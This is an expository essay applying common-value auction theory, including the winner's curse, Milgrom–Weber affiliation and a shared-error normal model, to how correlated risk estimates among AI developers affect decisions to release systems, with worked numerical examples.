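# Affiliated signals in common-value auctions as a model of correlated risk judgments among AI developers

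## Common-value auctions, the winner's curse and the release of AI systems

In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but none of them knows its value, so each bids on its own estimate. The most optimistic bidder tends to win, and tends to pay too much unless it allows for the fact that winning suggests its estimate was too high. Economists call this the winner's curse and have studied it since the early 1970s, often with oil and gas leases in mind. The same reasoning applies when any one of several parties can act on its own judgment, such as by releasing an AI system whose dangers are in dispute, because the party that acts is likely to be the one most optimistic about the result.

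Arguments about such steps usually treat the parties' mistakes as independent. That assumption may fit AI developers poorly, since they can read the same research and run similar tests. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) models bidders whose estimates move together. No published work appears to apply this model in full to AI developers, and it is not obvious how much of it carries over.

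### The sale of offshore oil leases

The US government leases tracts of the seabed to oil companies through sealed-bid auctions. Milgrom and Weber note that a single sale in the Gulf of Mexico on 30 September 1980 raised $2.8 billion from 147 tracts, the most expensive of which went for $165 million. A company can survey a tract with seismic equipment before the sale but cannot drill an exploratory well, so it bases its bid on indirect evidence, which experts interpret differently.

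Three employees of the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, explained in 1971 why this is dangerous for the bidder. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, Arco had once won everything it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three had the job of preventing a repeat. They also observed that the whole industry was earning little in the Gulf. Excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheaper, the area had paid, in their words, "something less than the local credit union" (quoted in Thaler 1988, *The Winner's Curse*).

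Their explanation applies even when every company's geologists are competent. Suppose a tract is worth $100 million, and each company's experts are equally likely to estimate its value at $80 million, $100 million or $120 million, independently of the other companies' experts. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. But the higher of two such estimates averages about $109 million, and the highest of five about $117 million. If five companies each bid their own estimate, the winner loses about $17 million on average. A company that checked its estimates for every tract it had bid on would find them correct on average, even though its estimates for the tracts it had won were too high. *On Competitive Bidding* examined the engineers' hypothesis in a formal model, supported it and found that it holds much more generally.

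Whether oil companies actually suffered the winner's curse is harder to establish. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, and on 77% of the tracts the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Thaler, who reports these figures, grants that they do not prove irrational bidding. He also reports a later study by Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969. At a discount rate of 12.5%, the companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value, and 62% of the leases were dry. They lost money even though the oil price rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which no bidder could have expected.

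Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau reanalyzed the same sales using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and found that the companies would have made a profit even if real oil prices had stayed flat. Their data still partly support the engineers. Of 18 companies or consortia that bid often, 12 would have earned more by scaling all their bids down, and Texaco would have earned the most by multiplying its bids by 0.15.

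In *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Kagel (2003) lists further reasons for caution. Many economists doubted that companies with so much at stake would repeat the same mistake for years. A more cynical reading was that public talk of a curse could help rivals coordinate on lower bids. Average profits were negative on tracts that drew seven or more bidders, but most tracts drew fewer than six, so companies may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more. More recently, Martin, Pesendorfer and Shannon find that bidders for oil and gas leases in New Mexico systematically bid too little, rather than too much, given what the tracts turned out to yield.

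So the field data leave the behaviour of the companies open. The arithmetic of the highest estimate does not depend on them.

### Private values, common values and three kinds of auction

The arithmetic matters only when bidders are estimating the same thing, which they are not in a private-value auction. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, which each bidder values independently of the others. Its example of a common value is a raw diamond. Dealers want it for the resale value of the cut stones, which is much the same for all of them, and a dealer who could see the others' estimates would revise its own. Many real sales combine private and common values. Companies bidding for a gas field face the same unknown quantity of gas but have different extraction costs.

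Three auction formats recur in the theory. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an English auction, the price rises openly until one bidder remains.

In a second-price auction with private values, a bidder should bid exactly what the prize is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. This strategy is of little use in a common-value auction, where the bidder does not know what the prize is worth and has to consider what the other bidders know. An English auction helps somewhat, because a bidder can see the prices at which others drop out.

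### Two meanings of the winner's curse

Auction theorists call each bidder's private estimate its signal. The economist Robert Wilson gave the first equilibrium analysis of bidding on such signals in 1969, using what is now called the mineral-rights model. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) explains the model's main point with two bidders. If V is the true value of the prize and x₁ is the first bidder's signal, that bidder's best estimate before the sale is E[V | x₁], the expected value of V given x₁. If both bidders use the same rule, under which a higher signal means a higher bid, the first bidder learns from winning that the second bidder's signal, x₂, was lower. Its best estimate then falls to E[V | x₁, x₂ < x₁].

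A rational bidder knows before the sale that its bid will matter only if its signal is the highest, so it can bid as though it already knew that it was. Winning is still bad news about the item's value, but the bid already allows for it. A bidder who overlooks this bids too much and, on average, regrets it.

People use "winner's curse" in two senses, which causes much confusion. Kagel complains that theorists mean the drop in expected value, typically in models whose bidders fully allow for it, whereas he and other experimenters mean the systematic failure to allow for it: "you win, you lose money, and you curse." Thaler counts two outcomes as a curse. The winner may lose money, or may make a profit but find that the prize is worth less than its experts had estimated. Thaler adds that neither can occur if all the bidders are rational.

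The theorists' meaning of "winner's curse" is better for a comparison with AI developers, because it describes an effect that occurs whether or not anyone has made a mistake. In this sense, the winner's curse is the fall in a prize's expected value once a bidder learns that its signal was the highest. Naive bidders, who ignore this fall, overpay.

A bidder in a first-price, common-value auction has two reasons to bid below its own estimate, a practice called bid shading. It must first lower the estimate to correct for the winner's curse, since winning suggests the estimate was too high. It must then subtract a profit margin, as even a bidder who knew the prize's exact value would do, because paying full value gains it nothing. More rivals call for a larger correction but a smaller margin. With 50 rivals, a bidder has to bid closer to its limit to stand a chance, but Capen and his colleagues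 wrote that it should feel "ill" if it wins, since its estimate was probably far too high.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, applied this reasoning to decisions that involve no purchase. In one of their examples, each of twenty technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that spraying would do more harm than good, but one concludes the opposite and sprays, which affects all twenty. Each nation may have judged carefully and in good faith, but the outcome depended on the most favourable of the twenty judgments. The unilateralist's curse is the excess of harmful actions that arises when any one of several well-meaning parties can act on its own estimate.

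Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse and the winner's curse have "the same basic structure", but that the parties want different things. A bidder wants the prize if it is good for the bidder, while the agents in the unilateralist's curse want to act only if acting is good for everyone. The problem therefore doesn't depend on selfishness. It can arise even when the group's average opinion is very accurate, because one party can act on the highest estimate. Adding more parties makes the problem worse, because the highest of many estimates tends to be further above the truth than the highest of a few.

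They also describe a counterpart to bid shading. An agent should evaluate the action as if its own estimate were the most favourable and everyone else would refrain, because its choice changes the outcome only in that case. An agent that does this will need a more favourable estimate before it acts than it would if it were deciding alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also uses the term "winner's curse", but for a race to build advanced AI in which the developers who most fear catastrophe, and their rivals' weaker precautions, have the strongest incentive to finish first. In this section, the term refers to the effect of selecting the most optimistic estimate.

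### From bidders to AI developers

Several companies may each be able to release the same kind of AI system, and none of them can measure in advance how it would affect everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 during an internal debate about how fast to go. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His remark concerns the pace of development rather than the merits of one release, but both depend on much the same uncertain facts.

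The auction terms translate as follows.

| In an auction | In the release of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Bidder | Developer |
| Common value of the prize | Net value of releasing the system: its benefits to everyone minus its harms |
| Signal | One developer's private estimate of that net value |
| High signal | Low perceived risk |
| Winner | The most optimistic developer, which releases when others would hold back |
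| Bid shading | Raising the release threshold, the lowest signal at which the developer releases |

For given benefits, a developer that thinks a system is very dangerous has a low signal, and the developer with the lowest estimate of risk corresponds to the winning bidder. A naive developer releases the system whenever its own estimate of the net value is above zero.

Applying the auction model to AI releases assumes that a release has the same value whichever developer carries it out, as Bostrom and colleagues assume for their agents. But developers also have revenue and reputation at stake, which are private values in auction terms. Developers also do not always decide on a release alone. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes press reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the request of the US administration.

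### The assumption of independent errors

Bostrom and colleagues model each agent's estimate as the true value plus a random error, and assume that the errors are independent. In Wilson's mineral-rights model, the errors are also independent. The estimates in these models are still correlated, because a rich tract raises everyone's estimate of it. But once the true value is fixed, one company's overestimate does not make another's more likely.

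In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede in a note that real agents are likely to have different prior beliefs and "non-independent information". They write that allowing for this would require a far more complex model, which they do not build. In another note, they say that a general bias towards optimism makes harmful action more likely even when there is only one agent, and they set it aside as unrelated to the curse. That is reasonable for their purposes, but in any single case, an error that every party picked up from the same source would look exactly like a general bias. Shared errors can also undermine one of their preferred remedies, majority voting, which they say reduces group bias provided that individual biases are at least partly independent.

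Shared errors could matter a great deal, but the direction of their effect is less obvious. Suppose the five oil companies had all bought one survey and read it in the same way. Their estimates would be identical, so there would be no most optimistic bidder, and the winner would learn nothing from winning. But whenever the survey was wrong, they would all be wrong, and none would have a rival's lower estimate as a warning. AI developers presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and neither extreme makes clear whether they should be more or less cautious than the independent model implies.

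## What affiliation is, and how shared errors differ from shared truth

A model that drops the assumption of independent errors must define what it means for estimates to move together. Milgrom and Weber use a strong definition, which they call affiliation. Roughly, signals are affiliated if a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely, in every region of their range. Developers' signals can be affiliated whether the developers agree because they have all noticed the same facts or because they have all made the same mistake.

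### The affiliation inequality

Let z and z′ be two possible outcomes, each of which lists one signal per developer. Taking the higher of the two signals for each developer gives a third outcome, z∨z′, and taking the lower gives a fourth, z∧z′. If f is the joint probability density of the signals, they are affiliated when, for every choice of z and z′,

f(z∨z′) f(z∧z′) ≥ f(z) f(z′).

Signals are affiliated if the likelihoods of two outcomes, one with all the high signals and one with all the low signals, have a product at least as large as that for two outcomes that mix the same high and low signals. The definition can also cover other uncertain quantities, such as the true value of the prize.

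Suppose that developers A and B each report that a system is "safe" (a high signal) or "unsafe" (a low signal), with these invented probabilities:

| | B: unsafe | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| **A: safe** | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The inequality can fail only when it compares the two disagreements. Let z be the outcome in which A reports "safe" and B "unsafe", and z′ the reverse. The higher report for each developer is then "safe", and the lower is "unsafe". The probabilities of the two agreements multiply to 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, and those of the two disagreements to 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The first product is larger, so the reports are affiliated. Independent signals also count as affiliated, because they make the two products equal.

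Dividing instead of multiplying gives another way to read the table. When A reports "unsafe", B is 0.75 times as likely to report "safe" as "unsafe" (0.15 ÷ 0.20). When A reports "safe", B is 3.3 times as likely to (0.50 ÷ 0.15). This is an instance of the monotone likelihood ratio property. If g(x | s) is the density of a signal x given some other quantity s, the property requires that, whenever x′ > x and s′ > s,

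g(x′ | s′) / g(x | s′) ≥ g(x′ | s) / g(x | s).

Here s is the other developer's report. s can also be the true value, in which case the property means that high signals become relatively more likely as that value rises.

For smooth densities that are positive everywhere, there is a test by calculus. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The inequality then requires that raising one signal adds more to ln f when another signal is high than when it is low. For small changes, this means that

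∂² ln f / ∂zᵢ∂zⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair i ≠ j.

### Why positive correlation is not enough

In a table with two rows and two columns, affiliation is the same thing as non-negative correlation, because the covariance of the two reports equals the difference between the two products. Such tables can therefore mislead, and Klemperer (2004), in *A Survey of Auction Theory*, warns that two possible signals per bidder are too few for a proper discussion of correlation. The two ideas come apart once the developers can also report "unclear":

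| | B: unsafe | B: unclear | B: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **A: unclear** | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **A: safe** | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The reports have a correlation of 0.54 when scored as −1, 0 and 1. But the inequality fails in the top left corner, where 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 is less than 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The relationship is negative among the cases in which neither developer reports "safe": B reports "unclear" in 29% of those cases when A reports "unsafe", but in only 17% when A reports "unclear".

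Correlation is an average over the whole table, whereas Klemperer describes affiliation as something like positive correlation everywhere. Affiliation in this three-by-three table requires the inequality to hold for all nine ways of choosing two rows and two columns. De Castro and Paarsch show in *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* (2010) that if the table is symmetric, three of these inequalities imply the rest.

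The corners matter because a bidder that wins can rule out the outcomes in which a rival had a higher signal, which leaves only part of the table. Milgrom and Weber prove that if the variables are affiliated, the expected value of anything that rises with them cannot fall when one of the signals rises or when the known bounds on a signal move up. Unlike positive correlation alone, affiliation therefore guarantees that a higher signal never lowers a bidder's estimate of the prize's value, even after the bidder accounts for having won.

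De Castro (2009), in *Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models*, ranks seven definitions of positive dependence from the weakest, positive correlation, to the strongest, affiliation. The table above satisfies one of the stronger definitions, in which a better report from A shifts B's whole distribution upwards, making B less likely to report "unsafe" and less likely to report anything short of "safe". This property does not guarantee the main results of the theory. Under affiliation, a second-price auction raises at least as much money on average as a first-price auction, but de Castro proves that the order can reverse when signals have only this weaker property. A first-price auction may then also lack an equilibrium in which bidders with higher values bid more.

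De Castro also shows that affiliated densities are rare among continuous densities, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can make any of them non-affiliated. This seems a weak objection by itself, since economists constantly assume independence, which is even narrower. A more serious objection is that the usual intuition for affiliation, that one high estimate makes others more likely, supports the weaker definitions equally well. So even if developers' risk estimates plausibly move together, that does not show they are affiliated.

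### A test on road contracts

De Castro and Paarsch looked for affiliation in auctions where Michigan's Department of Transportation awarded road-resurfacing contracts to the lowest bidder. The firms' costs could well move together, since they buy energy and paving materials in the same markets.

The sample was 278 auctions with three bidders each. Bids ranged from about $42,000 to $5.7 million per mile, mostly because the jobs differed, so the researchers first removed the variation that the state engineer's cost estimate could explain. They then sorted the remainder as low, medium or high and measured how much the fit worsened when they imposed the affiliation inequalities. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, fell only from −715.72 to −716.49, and the test did not reject affiliation. Under independence the fit was far worse, at −784.67. An earlier run with only two classes of bid was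 inconclusive.

This result is encouraging for the theory, but the test is coarse. With three classes, it cannot detect a violation within any one of them, and with a single class it could never reject affiliation. De Castro and Paarsch also caution that the firms may have known things about each job that the researchers did not, which would make the firms' private signals look more strongly correlated than they were. The study treats each firm's cost as its own, so there is no common value for the firms to misjudge together.

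### Two reasons for agreement

Because errors are independent in Wilson's mineral rights model, its joint density is a simple product. If h is the density of the true value s, and g is the density of each signal given s, then

f(s, x₁, …, xₙ) = h(s) g(x₁ | s) … g(xₙ | s).

If g has the monotone likelihood ratio property, each factor satisfies the affiliation inequality. Multiplying non-negative functions that satisfy the inequality preserves it, so the true value and the signals are affiliated. In this model, all the agreement between bidders comes from the true value.

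Milgrom and Weber also define a "generalized mineral rights model", in which the prize is still worth the same to everyone but the signals need not be independent given its value. For example, two AI developers might make similar errors because they rely on the same faulty test for dangerous capabilities. Milgrom and Weber note that affiliation allows for positively correlated errors, so most of their theorems apply whether signals are correlated because of shared errors or because they reflect the same true value.

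Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, use causal graphs to explain where such dependence can come from. In one type of graph, arrows run from the true value to each agent's signal, as when several instruments measure the same quantity. Anyone who knows the value can learn nothing more about one signal from another. In the other type, arrows run from features of the world to both the value and the signals. For example, a car's age, mileage and condition help determine its value, and each dealer predicts the value from the features they have looked at. If the mileage happens to be misleading, two dealers who both looked at it will tend to make the same error, and their predictions remain related even when the car's value is known.

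The second type of graph seems closer to how a developer judges a new system's risk, since the developer has to infer that risk from features such as test results. Wellman and colleagues report that errors of this type are almost never independent when signals have two possible values. The only possible exception is one special way of determining the value, in which each agent sees every feature but one and no two agents miss the same feature.

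The dependence can also be negative. Suppose that a car's value is the sum of two features, and that each of two dealers examines a different one. Among cars of equal value, the better a car looks to one dealer, the worse it must look to the other. Dividing the work can therefore push the dealers' errors in opposite directions. The model used for the worked examples in the following sections covers only positive dependence, which overlapping sources produce.

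### The shared-error model

The shared-error model has a true value V, which is normally distributed with mean μ and variance τ². Developer i receives the signal

Xᵢ = V + C + eᵢ,

where C is an error common to all developers and eᵢ is developer i's private error. Both are normal with mean zero, and V, C and all the private errors are independent of one another. C has variance ρσ², and each eᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The total error of every signal therefore has variance σ² whatever ρ is, and ρ is the fraction of that variance that is shared. It is also the correlation between any two developers' errors. Setting ρ to 0 gives a mineral rights model.

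Raising ρ doesn't affect how accurate each developer is alone, but it changes the value of a second opinion. The next table shows this for two developers with τ² = σ² = 1. The variance of V is 1 before any signals are observed, and one signal reduces it to 0.50.

| Error correlation ρ | Correlation between the two signals | Variance of V after seeing both signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
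| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

At ρ = 0.9 the developers almost always agree, but the second signal adds hardly anything to the first.

To check for affiliation, consider the joint density of V and all n signals. Given V = v, the signals are normal with mean v, and their errors have a covariance matrix Σ with σ² on the diagonal and ρσ² everywhere else. Apart from a constant, the log density is

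−(v − μ)²/2τ² − ½ (x − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − v),

where x − v is the list of signals with v subtracted from each. Inverting Σ and differentiating gives, for any two signals,

∂² ln f / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ρ / [σ²(1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)],

and, for the true value and any signal,

∂² ln f / ∂v∂xᵢ = 1 / [σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)].

Both expressions are non-negative when 0 ≤ ρ < 1, so the true value and the signals are affiliated. The calculation is necessary because non-negative pairwise correlations do not guarantee affiliation among three or more normal variables. At ρ = 1 the signals are identical and have no joint density, so the test does not apply. The more general definition in Milgrom and Weber's appendix covers this case, but equilibrium may then require bidders to randomize their bids.

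This list of variables omits the shared error C, which is legitimate because C does not affect what the prize is worth. If C were added, the variables would no longer be affiliated, because for any given signal, a larger shared error implies a lower true value.

In the model, agreement between signals does not by itself reveal its cause. Suppose first that τ² = 1, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0, and then that τ² = 0.5, σ² = 1.5 and ρ = 1/3. In both cases every signal has mean μ and variance 2, and any two signals have a correlation of 0.5, so no amount of data on the signals could distinguish the cases. But a developer whose signal is one unit above μ should raise its estimate of V by 0.5 in the first case and by only 0.25 in the second. With unlimited signals, it could learn V exactly in the first case, but in the second V would still have a conditional variance of 0.25. A test that uses only bids, like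 the one in Michigan, cannot distinguish the cases because doing so requires evidence about outcomes or about the sources of the estimates.

Normal errors are convenient to assume, but the assumption affects whether signals are affiliated. De Castro points out that signals consisting of a common value plus independent errors are affiliated only if the error density is strongly unimodal, meaning that its logarithm is concave. The normal density meets this condition, but densities with fat tails do not. Suppose that a safety test is usually accurate but occasionally breaks and gives a wildly favourable score. A good score is then evidence of safety, but an extremely good one probably means that the test broke. The developer with the best score may therefore have the least reason for optimism, and releasing whenever the score passes a threshold would be the wrong kind of rule.

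### One number for each developer

The shared-error model sums up everything a developer knows in one number, as Milgrom and Weber's theory does for a bidder. In a footnote, Milgrom and Weber describe this as "two substantive assumptions": the number must capture all that a bidder knows about the value of the prize, and all that the bidder knows about its rivals' signals. They grant that it is generally difficult to derive such a number from several pieces of information, and they avoid the difficulty by treating each signal as a value estimate that is its owner's only information.

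This is doubtful for a developer that has read a public report and also run private tests. Suppose the report adds either 0 or 2 points to every developer's safety score, and a private test adds either 0 or 2 points to the score of the developer that ran it, with all results independent and equally likely. A developer with a score of 2 may have seen a good report and a bad test, in which case its rival scores 3 on average, or a bad report and a good test, in which case its rival scores 1 on average. The developer should expect quite different behaviour from its rival in these two cases, even though its own score is the same.

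If a good private test is worth 3 points instead, affiliation also fails. A score of 3 means that the report was bad, so the rival averages 1.5. A score of 2 means that the report was good, so the rival averages 3.5. A developer that scores 3 should therefore expect a more pessimistic rival than one that scores 2, even though the two developers' scores are positively correlated. In a similar example from de Castro, bidders for an oil lease have affiliated estimates of the field's size and affiliated estimates of the oil's quality, but their estimates of the lease's value are not affiliated.

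The shared-error model rules out such cases by assuming that no developer can observe C separately from its private error. The model fits developers that have absorbed a common mistake without knowing which part of their estimate comes from it. A developer that knows exactly what its rivals have read can reason about them better than the model allows.

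## How shared errors change the size of the winner's curse

In the shared-error model, each signal is the true value V plus a shared error C and a private error eᵢ. Only the private errors differ between bidders, so they determine who wins. This makes it fairly easy to work out how the winner's curse changes as ρ, the shared fraction of the error variance, rises.

### The winner has the largest private error

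Suppose that N bidders receive signals about the same prize. V and C move all the signals equally and cannot affect their ranking. The highest signal is therefore

max Xᵢ = V + C + max eᵢ,

which exceeds the true value by C + max eᵢ. Over many auctions C averages zero, leaving only the average of the largest private error. Each private error has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), and the expected value of the largest error is proportional to that standard deviation. If m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables, the winner overestimates the prize on average by

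σ√(1 − ρ) × m(N).

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page by Gwern, lists m(N) as 0.56 for two bidders, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With σ = 1, the average overestimates are as follows:

| Error correlation ρ | 2 bidders | 5 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Because the overestimate scales with the square root of the unshared error variance, moderate sharing has a limited effect. Sharing half the error variance lowers the overestimate by only 29%, and halving the overestimate requires sharing three quarters of the variance. Five bidders at ρ = 0.5 have about the same average overestimate as three bidders with independent errors. The effect is much stronger at ρ = 0.9, where it takes 17 bidders to match the average overestimate of two with independent errors.

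*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to calculate the averages of ranked, equally correlated normal variables from those of independent ones. The result also covers negative correlations, which can arise when bidders divide up the evidence. If two bidders' errors are exact opposites (ρ = −1), the higher estimate is too high by 0.80σ on average, compared with 0.56σ for independent errors, even though the average of the two estimates is exactly right.

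The assumption of normal errors matters less here than it did for affiliation. Thompson and Wright, in *Equilibrium Bidding Strategies in Common-Value Sealed-Bid Auctions*, use "winner's curse" for the average overestimate and assume independent errors, but they allow almost any smooth error distribution. For a given number of bidders, the overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. The factor √(1 − ρ) therefore still applies to other distributions, provided the private errors shrink without their distribution changing shape. Only m(N) changes, sometimes only slightly. With five bidders, it is 1.15 for errors spread evenly over a fixed range and 1.16 for normal errors.

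### What disagreement between bidders reveals

The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of British actuaries, derived the same factor for insurance, where the insurer that most underestimates a customer's claims tends to offer the lowest price and win the business. The actuaries were struck that the factor does not depend on the average cost of claims, its variance, or its correlation with the insurers' estimates.

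Their ρ is the correlation between the estimates, not between the errors. The result is the same either way, because both versions reduce to the variance of the private errors, which can be measured from the spread of the bidders' estimates. An observer who saw all the estimates in many auctions could therefore work out the winner's average overestimate without knowing why the bidders agreed as much as they did.

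The working party also built an imaginary price-comparison website from real quotes for household insurance. It assumed that customers always took the cheapest quote and that the total cost of claims stayed the same. As the number of insurers on the site rose from 1 to 39, claims rose from 60% to 97% of premiums. The second insurer added seven percentage points and the 39th only 0.2. These results are close to what the formula implies. If quotes are normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 18% of the average premium is needed to reach 97% with 39 insurers, and the same standard deviation gives 67% with two, as the working party found.

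However, the spread of the quotes would not reveal a risk that every insurer had overlooked, such as a rise in flooding.

### The error that remains

Since C does not affect the ranking, picking the highest signal does not favour auctions in which C is positive. It does not remove C either. Averaging all the signals wouldn't help much, since the average of N signals still has an error variance of

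σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

With σ = 1 and independent errors, the average of five signals has a standard error of 0.45. At ρ = 0.5 the standard error rises to 0.77, and adding more signals cannot bring it below 0.71.

As ρ rises, the winner's error thus becomes smaller on average but harder to predict. With five bidders, its standard deviation is 0.67 at ρ = 0, 0.85 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.97 at ρ = 0.9. Overestimates also become less common. The textbook chapter *20.5 The Winner's Curse and Linkage* notes that the highest of five independent estimates is too high 97% of the time, because it is too low only if all five are. At ρ = 0.5, the shared error C has the same variance as each private error, and the highest estimate is too low only if −C is larger than all five private errors. Each of six independent draws from the same distribution is equally likely to be the largest, so this happens one time in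 six, and the winner overestimates the prize 83% of the time. As ρ approaches 1, that figure falls toward 50%.

Because C averages zero, the shared errors cancel over a long series of auctions if each has a new draw of C. This may happen for an oil company that bids on hundreds of tracts, but not if the whole industry interprets seismic data using the same faulty method, since C could then have the same sign in every sale. A party that makes one large, irreversible decision gets only one draw of C, so the error cannot average out.

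The distinction also affects how a bidder should use its own record. The textbook advice for a bidder with independent errors is to find σ from its past inaccuracies and subtract m(N)σ from its estimate. But when bidders share errors, those inaccuracies include the shared part. With five bidders and ρ = 0.9, a bidder that followed this advice would subtract 1.16σ to correct an average overestimate of only 0.37σ.

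### The fall in expected value

The average overestimate is how much a naive bidder overpays if it bids its own signal. The winner's curse, defined earlier as the fall in the prize's expected value after a win, equals this amount if the bidder knew nothing about the prize beforehand, as the textbook assumes. But a bidder with prior knowledge already gives its signal less than full weight, so it lowers its estimate by less when it wins.

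In an example with two bidders, μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the first bidder receives a signal of 1. The signal has variance 2 and covariance 1 with V, so before the auction the bidder expects the prize to be worth 1/2 = 0.50. At ρ = 0.5, the rest of the calculation is as follows.

The two signals have a covariance of 1.5. Given its own signal of 1, the first bidder expects its rival's signal to be 1.5/2 = 0.75, with a variance of 2 − 1.5²/2 = 0.875 (a standard deviation of 0.935). Conditional on the first bidder's signal, V and the rival's signal have a covariance of 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. Each unit the rival's signal falls below 0.75 therefore lowers the expected value of V by 0.25/0.875 = 0.286.

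If the first bidder wins, it learns that the rival's signal was below 1. This limit is (1 − 0.75)/0.935 = 0.267 standard deviations above the rival's expected signal. Let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Given that the rival's signal is below the limit, its average is

0.75 − 0.935 × φ(0.267)/Φ(0.267) = 0.155.

That is 0.595 lower than the bidder expected before it won, so the expected value of the prize falls by 0.286 × 0.595 = 0.17, to 0.33.

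The same method gives the results for other values of ρ. The bidder's signal of 1 is the sum of the true value, the shared error and the private error, and the method also gives the expected size of each part. The next table lists these sizes, rounded, before and after the bidder learns that it has won.

| Error correlation ρ | True value | Shared error | Private error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 → 0.27 | 0 → 0 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
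| 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.38 | 0.05 → 0.21 |

A bidder who wins learns that its private error was probably larger than it had thought. Because its signal is still 1, it must lower its combined estimate of the other two parts, the true value and the shared error C. With independent errors, the whole reduction falls on the true value. With shared errors, part of it falls on C, so the winner's curse shrinks. The curse also shrinks because the private error is smaller, so winning raises the bidder's estimate of that error by less.

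In this example, the curse is 0.23 at ρ = 0, 0.17 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 at ρ = 0.9. It shrinks a little more slowly than √(1 − ρ).

More rivals make the differences larger. If the bidder with a signal of 1 beats four rivals instead of one, the expected value of the prize falls from 0.50 to −0.09 when errors are independent. That is below μ = 0, the value the bidder expected before it had a signal. The corresponding value is 0.11 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.33 at ρ = 0.9, so at these correlations the bidder's estimate after winning is still higher than it was before the favourable signal.

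In the table, the bidder at ρ = 0.9 attributes nearly half of its signal to shared error before the auction and 0.38 of it afterwards. Almost all its protection against C comes from its prior knowledge, which led it to estimate a value of only 0.50 from a signal of 1. If μ or τ came from the same mistaken source as the signals, this protection would be weaker than the model suggests.

### Errors of different sizes

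Winkler and Brooks modelled dependent errors directly in *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates* (1980), two years before Milgrom and Weber published their theory. They studied how this dependence affects the winner's curse and determined optimal bidding strategies. Engelbrecht-Wiggans's 1979 survey, *Auctions and Bidding Models*, describes their model as one in which each bidder observes the true value plus a normally distributed error.

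The survey also gives an example that the equal-variance formula does not cover. Two bidders have perfectly correlated errors, but one bidder's error is always twice the other's. Each bids its estimate. When the errors are positive, the less accurate bidder wins and overpays. When they are negative, the more accurate bidder wins because its estimate is not as far below the true value, and it pays less than the prize is worth. The more accurate bidder therefore makes a profit on average.

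It is easy to put numbers on this. If the smaller error has a standard deviation of σ, the better-informed bidder gains an average of 0.40σ per auction and the other loses 0.80σ. The seller receives the difference, so the price is 0.40σ too high on average. A formula for any two bidders with unbiased, jointly normal errors gives the same result. The average overestimate by the higher of the two is

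SD(ε₁ − ε₂)/√(2π),

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the total errors and SD is the standard deviation of their difference. If both errors have a standard deviation of σ, this becomes σ√(1 − ρ)/√π, which is the earlier result for N = 2.

The size of the winner's curse therefore depends on how much the errors differ, and perfectly correlated errors can still differ in size. For example, two AI developers might rely on the same flawed evidence, but one might give it twice as much weight. That developer would appear more optimistic whenever the evidence was too favourable, so selecting the highest signal would select the developer that trusted the evidence more. The shared-error model leaves this out because it assumes that C enters every signal with equal weight.

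### Different sources of correlation

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, explain that the winner's curse is larger when the value of the prize is more uncertain or there are more bidders, because both widen the range of estimates. This is right for uncertainty from private errors, but a larger shared error makes everyone less certain without spreading the estimates further apart.

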